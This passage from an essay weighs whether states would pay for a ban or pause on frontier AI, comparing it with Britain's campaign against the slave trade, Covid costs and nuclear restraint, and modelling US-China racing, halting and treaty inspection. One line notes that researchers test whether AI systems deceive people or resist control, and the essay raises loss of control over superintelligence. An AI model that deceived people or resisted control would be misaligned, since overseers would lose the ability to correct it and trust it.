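| Covid in the United States | About 4% | Hardly | A year or two | Yes |
| Development aid without commercial strings | 0.23% on average, 1975–1996 | Yes | Decades | No danger to the donor |
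| Germany's nuclear exit | A few tenths of a percent at most | Partly | Since 2011 | Only in accidents abroad |
| Weapons left unbuilt | Unknown, sometimes a saving | Rarely measured | Often permanent | Often |

Jones starts with Covid, which killed around 0.3 percent of Americans and cost the United States nearly 4 percent of GDP. The loss was more than twice the British estimate, but nobody approved it in advance, and it did not last. Jones attributes it to individuals who limited their own activity, so it is only partly evidence of what governments will impose. He also says there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. He and two colleagues had earlier calculated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a slightly higher death rate.

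Covid gives a rough idea of how much people pay for safety in practice. The lost activity, at 4 percent of GDP, came to about $3,400 a person. If it prevented about as many deaths as the disease caused, Americans paid roughly $1.1 million for each life saved, which is much closer to Chevalier's figure than to the official $10 million. At that price, removing a 1 percent risk of extinction would be worth about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for ten years. Removing a 5 percent risk would be worth 6.5 percent a year for ten years, well above anything Britain paid. The calculation is crude because nobody knows how many deaths people prevented by staying at home, and because Covid mostly killed old people, while extinction would kill people of all ages.

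Development aid is the best measure of what states spend for reasons other than their own safety, and it is small. In 2025 the British government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of GDP by 2027 to pay for more defence. Britain was already spending more than the 1.78 percent benchmark on defence every year, to protect itself from attacks that might never come. Some defence spending buys influence and jobs, but it still suggests that a state can sustain a cost of this size indefinitely when voters think their own security depends on it.

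Germany's nuclear exit is closer to a ban on AI because the country shut down a working technology. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the government reversed its recent decision to keep the reactors running longer. The last three closed in April 2023, only a few months late, even though Russia had cut off most of Germany's gas supply. The exit probably cost several billion euros a year, including the harm from burning more coal, in an economy of about €4 trillion. Germany therefore kept to a ban through an energy crisis without having had a major nuclear accident itself. But it could buy electricity from other sources, and the ban cost far less than giving up AI probably would.

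States have also declined to develop some powerful weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. States also gave up most of the thirty or more nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. These decisions show that states sometimes forgo a strategic advantage, but they are weak evidence of how much income a state will give up. Many of the projects were expensive and had no civilian customers, so cancelling them saved money, whereas AI earns money at every stage of its development.

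None of these cases combines a high cost with a long duration and a danger that nobody had seen. The Covid response was expensive but short, while aid and the nuclear exit lasted longer but cost little. British abolition comes closest, which is a good reason to keep it in the comparison even if its supporters had different motives.

### Paying to avoid a danger that nobody has seen

Covid filled hospitals within weeks, and television showed the Fukushima reactor buildings exploding. But the catastrophe that supporters of an AI ban fear has never happened, and experts disagree about whether it could. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. These estimates are opinions, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt that voters will give up a large part of their future income because of them.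 The low spending on asteroids supports that doubt.

Supporters of a ban can reply that Britain paid to end the slave trade even though nobody could prove that the divine punishment many abolitionists feared was coming. Supporters of a ban have better evidence than the abolitionists did, because researchers can test whether AI systems deceive people or resist control.

The reply is a good one, but the abolitionists had two advantages. Many Britons already believed that God punished sinful nations, so the abolitionists only had to persuade them that slavery was such a sin. Their cause also didn't depend on that fear, because anyone who doubted that God would punish England could still see that slave traders were kidnapping people and working them to death. Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone may have other reasons to oppose it, such as lost jobs, but a tax or a retraining scheme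 could address most of those.

Disagreement about the danger also makes the British case relevant again. A ban is insurance for people who think AI might kill them, and Jones's calculations estimate how much of it is worth buying. Everyone else would only lose by it, because of beliefs they don't share. British sugar buyers who cared little about slavery were in much the same position after 1835, when Parliament made them pay more for sugar for eleven years.

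## Military advantage and rivals that do not take part

The fifth premise of the benchmark argument is that rivalry between states does not make AI different in kind from the slave trade. When Britain gave up the trade, it lost much of its sugar market to competitors, which was expensive but not dangerous. A country that halts AI development while a rival continues might lose a war, or have to concede to the rival without fighting.

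### Relative gains

Relative gains are changes in a state's wealth or power compared with its rivals'. If a treaty makes one country 3 percent richer and its enemy 10 percent richer, the first country has gained in absolute terms but lost in relative terms. Realists, who explain states' actions as the pursuit of security and power, think the relative change matters more because a government can turn wealth into armed force and no higher authority protects weak states.

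Kaufmann and Pape conclude that, by this reasoning, a state should never offend a military power whose choice of allies might matter in a future war, or let its own wealth fall relative to others'. It could therefore join a costly moral campaign only if every important military power took part and they all shared the cost equally. Even Britain, France and the United States acting together should have left the slave trade alone, because Prussia, Russia and Austria would have gained relative to all three.

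Britain ignored this logic for sixty years and supplied nearly all the ships that policed the slave trade. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slavers from flying its flag. Between 1805 and 1850, the British share of the world's sugar output fell from 55 to 15 percent.

Much of the estimated cost to Britain came from acting alone. If every country had stopped importing slaves in 1807, all sugar planters would have faced the same shortage of labour, and Britain might have kept most of its share of a smaller market.

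### Why Britain could afford it

Britain became less competitive in sugar but kept its naval advantage. Parliament abolished the slave trade sixteen months after the victory at Trafalgar removed the threat from the French and Spanish fleets. Napoleon could still beat Britain's allies on land, but he could no longer hope to invade Britain. The timing is only weak evidence that naval security helped abolition pass, because an abolition bill had narrowly failed in 1805 before the battle, and the change of government in 1806 probably mattered more.

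The slave trade added little to Britain's naval power. Its defenders said it trained seamen who could serve in wartime, but the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson collected crew lists showing how many of them died on the voyage. Sugar duties helped to pay for the navy, but Kaufmann and Pape estimate the lost customs revenue at only 0.08 percent of national income.

The total loss was also too small to change the balance of power. On their figures, Britain lost about 2 percent of the income it would otherwise have had, and its industry was growing faster than its rivals'. With AI, the gap could be much larger. If AI added 1 percentage point of growth a year, a country that gave it up alone would be about 9 percent poorer by the tenth year than it could have been, while its rival would have all of AI's gains.

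It also mattered who gained at Britain's expense. By the late 1830s the only large slave importers left were Cuba and Brazil, and Kaufmann and Pape find little evidence that British policymakers worried about gains by such weak states. Their finding is less convincing for the earlier decades. France was Britain's main enemy until 1815 and kept slaves in its colonies until 1848, and its merchants took over some of the African business that Britain had left. British governments accepted these French gains too, so the case is still a meaningful test of realism, though a mild one.

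### Weak states and strong ones

Britain treated foreign governments very differently depending on their strength. It began searching Portuguese ships without authorisation in 1839, and by 1842 this had produced a satisfactory treaty. It did the same to Brazilian ships in 1845, when Brazil announced that it would leave its treaty with Britain. In 1850 the navy burned slave depots on the Brazilian shore and pursued slavers inland.

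Britain was much more careful with the United States. In 1841 it claimed only a "right of visit", which would let a British officer check whether a ship flying the American flag was entitled to fly it. The Americans were furious, and Britain backed down. In 1858 the British navy began acting against slavers in Cuban waters, but Britain backed down again because it feared the United States might respond by seizing Cuba.

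France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but British seizures of French ships caused so much anger that Britain had to accept the agreement's suspension in 1845. French newspapers warned that in a war Britain would stir up slave revolts in French colonies. In 1845 William Hutt, who later led the attempt to withdraw the African squadron, asked the Commons how Britons would feel if American or Russian warships chased and burned British smugglers.

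Strong states mostly changed course for reasons of their own. France freed its slaves after the revolution of 1848, and the United States agreed to mutual searches of ships in 1862, when it was at war with its own slave states. A realist can't explain why Britain quarrelled with either country over slavery. But while Britain was willing to give up income for sixty years to end the slave trade, it would not fight a great power over it. The two countries that matter most for AI, the United States and China, are both great powers.

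### Did the quarrel with France help to cause a war?

Kaufmann and Pape also argue that the dispute over searches helped cause the Crimean War of 1853–56. In their account, it pushed Britain towards Russia, which misled Tsar Nicholas I about which side Britain would take.

If they are right, the campaign cost far more lives than the 5,000 they count. About 20,000 British soldiers died in the war, so attributing even a tenth of those deaths to the slave trade dispute would add 2,000.

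But their argument is weak in several places. As they acknowledge, a crisis over Egypt and Syria had already damaged the friendship between Britain and France in 1840, before the dispute over searches began. Britain sided with Russia in that crisis, so the two had drawn closer without a quarrel about slave ships. Nicholas had also visited London to discuss the Ottoman Empire in 1844, a year before Britain gave up its searches of French ships. Britain and France then fought the war as allies. The dispute may have made the tsar's mistake slightly more likely, but that isn't enough to justify adding the war to the cost of the campaign.

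### What governments expect from AI

The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so American officials who use the phrase often don't mean AI that far exceeds the best humans. They do think AI matters for national security. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending government policy and gave no measure of the threat. A Chinese official could make the same argument about American models, and then each side would be racing to defend itself against the other.

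*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists larger dangers, including cyberattacks, new biological weapons, and AI that could undermine nuclear deterrence and give states a reason to strike first.

According to Bessent, President Trump and President Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. They presumably discussed this because they thought AI might otherwise do so. But the agreement requires them to give up very little, since few generals want a machine to start a war and both armed forces can still use AI for planning, targeting and anything else short of the final decision. Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

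That competition is intensifying. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the best AI chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China's own chips are probably many years behind.

Trump has rejected an AI slowdown several times, although the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google support a coordinated one (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). On 26 September he compared fears about AI to a "hoax" and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Asked about working with China, he replied, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Two weeks earlier he had argued that winning the race would itself help to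 deal with the risks (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

Xi has been more cautious. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that at the Washington summit in September he said AI must develop under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for China and the United States to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. Still, a country gives up little by calling for coordination, especially when it is behind. Neither leader offered to stop building more powerful models.

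Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the United States and China have agreed to hold regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, though it isn't clear which incidents would count. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers only to "AI".

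### Whether a lead could be decisive

A small lead in AI could give a larger military advantage than a small lead in most weapons, because AI can speed up AI research. A country that was six months ahead might quickly get much further ahead. It might then be able to shut down its rival's networks, locate its submarines or design weapons that the rival couldn't counter. The rival would lose its independence, which can't be measured as a percentage of income. Britain spent around half its national income at the height of the Second World War to avoid such a defeat. A government that fears one from AI will give little weight to the 1.78 percent of national income that Britain gave up to end the slave trade.

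Nuclear weapons make a decisive lead harder to achieve. A country with missiles hidden at sea can destroy its enemy's cities even if it is behind in everything else, so the leading country would have to find nearly all the submarines or shoot down nearly all the missiles. Nobody has shown that AI could do either, but a government can't rule it out, and that fear could lead the weaker country to attack while its missiles still worked.

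Supporters of a ban can reply that a joint halt would leave the two countries' relative positions roughly unchanged. This is a good answer for the country that is behind, but the leader would still lose something, because much of a lead's value lies in the chance to extend it. The draft treaty lists the loss of America's technological lead among its costs.

They can also reply that building superintelligence first gives no advantage if its builder cannot control it, because the result would be a disaster. This argument is conclusive if loss of control is certain, but if it is only possible, a government has to weigh the danger against the advantage.

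### Halting alone and halting together

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models this choice as a game between two countries. The table shows what each choice is worth to one country, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Race** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In the game, surviving is worth 1 to each country and controlling advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one races alone. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 percent if both halt, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and halting subtracts 0.2. If both halt, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

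Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1.0 each. Compared with that outcome, a country that halts alone loses 0.4, but each gains 1.5 if both halt.

The numbers are illustrative, and Gan has no evidence for the most important one, the value of control. If the others stay the same, racing is the better choice only when control is worth more than twice as much as survival without it. Below that threshold, a country should halt whatever its rival does. Britain was below it in the case of the slave trade, because dominating the sugar market was worth far less than everything else it had. A president who believes that whoever wins at AI wins everything would put the value of control above the threshold.

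The danger matters just as much. In the next table, the chance of catastrophe is now the same whether one country races or both do, and a joint halt is still worth 2.5.

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Racing alone | Both racing | Halting alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Do what the rival does |
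| 80% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Halt, whatever the rival does |

The better choice changes when the risk from AI reaches about 34 percent, and again at 70 percent. Disagreements about whether rivalry rules out restraint are therefore partly disagreements about how dangerous AI is. Trump, who thinks the danger is a hoax, belongs in the top row, as do most AI researchers, whose median estimates of the risk were 5 to 10 percent. At that level of risk, a country would honour a joint halt only if it expected to be caught cheating.

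### How long one country can wait

A leader can still halt alone for a while without losing its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the United States in about six months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its progress comes from picking up the leader's discoveries, so it slows down when the leader stops making them.

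In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause is almost as safe alone as together. The chance of catastrophe is 29 percent if one country pauses alone, 27 percent if both pause, and 80 percent if both race. Longer pauses need the rival's agreement. Gan puts the risk of a two-year joint pause at about 7 percent, but that figure also depends on the large assumption that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's project, perhaps by stopping it. If the other country completes its own AI anyway, the risk is 79 percent, almost as high as in a race.

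Companies face a similar problem. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each put half their computing power into making AI more capable, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would cut this share to a tiny fraction and the risk to 6 percent. If one company adopts that pace alone, the other two cut their share only to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

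Governments have tools that companies lack, such as export controls and sanctions, so this is only a loose guide to what a state could achieve. But in September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the companies to keep racing as fast as before, because each still gains as much from getting ahead.

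### Checking that a rival has stopped

Foreign promises to give up the slave trade achieved little while other countries resisted searches by British warships. An AI agreement could fail in the same way, since promising restraint is much easier than letting a rival's inspectors in.

The draft treaty therefore relies heavily on inspection. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than sixteen Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover even fairly small data centres. The drafters accept that inspection might leak sensitive information.

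The United States and China would lead the agreement and bring in other countries with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, or with sanctions. If necessary, members would disrupt forbidden projects. The drafters expect that without global enforcement another country would reach the frontier within a couple of years. Britain's treatment of Portugal and Brazil is a fair precedent for this part of the plan, where powerful states impose a ban on weaker ones. It is a much weaker guide to getting the United States and China to agree, because Britain never forced a great power to give up the slave trade.

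Inspection does not have to be perfect to deter cheating. In Gan's game, a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, one that keeps the agreement gets 2.5, and one that is caught in time ends up in an open race worth 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32 percent

At that level, though, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, and a government that feared for its independence would want far better odds.

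Inspectors would also have less and less time to detect a secret project. Both countries keep acquiring chips during a pause, so a project that starts later runs faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the trailing country needs twelve months to catch up if it cheats at the start, but less than six if it cheats after two years. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, until they cost more than the agreement is worth. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, this happens after about nineteen months. Halving that cost extends the agreement to about thirty-two months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

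The draft treaty is meant to last for decades if necessary. Gan's dates are illustrative, and cheaper monitoring or limits on making new chips should push them back. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only eleven months.

A large American lead in chips should also make an agreement easier to enforce. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the assumed cost of monitoring. Trump gives the American lead as a reason to refuse an agreement, but if China closes the gap, a later president may be unable to make a deal that was possible in 2026.

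### Whether acting alone strengthens resolve

Although all this suggests that a country should wait for others before it halts, Kaufmann and Pape suggest that waiting may have a drawback. When states share a burden, each asks whether it is doing more than its share, which tends to reduce what they all contribute. A country that acts alone may see the cause as a matter of national pride, an attitude they sum up in Britain's case as "We must show the world".

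British policy gives this some support. Britain responded to most failures by doing more, and in 1850 Lord John Russell defended the African squadron partly on grounds of national honour. In foreign aid, Norway likewise gave about three and a half times as large a share of its income as the average donor, without waiting for the others to match it.

But the abolitionists wanted other countries to join Britain. In 1807 they expected others to follow, and in 1814 they collected 750,000 signatures urging the government to seek an end to the whole trade in the peace negotiations at Vienna. Other countries' refusal to stop trading gave the abolitionists' opponents one of their best arguments. Hutt cited the growing foreign trade, and his motion to withdraw the squadron won 154 votes. Nobody can know whether Britain would have done less with willing allies. The Dissenters' votes may be enough to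 explain why Britain persisted, even without national pride.

Britain also achieved something by acting alone, because every slave ship its navy captured meant freedom for the people on board, even if another ship got through. But if one country stops building superintelligence and another builds it a year or two later, the delay may save nobody unless someone uses the time to make AI safer, and voters might not stay proud of the policy for the sixty years that Britain's campaign lasted.

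National pride can also work against restraint. In 1850 it helped keep British ships on patrol against the slave trade off the African coast, but Trump's appeals to it in 2026 are about beating China.
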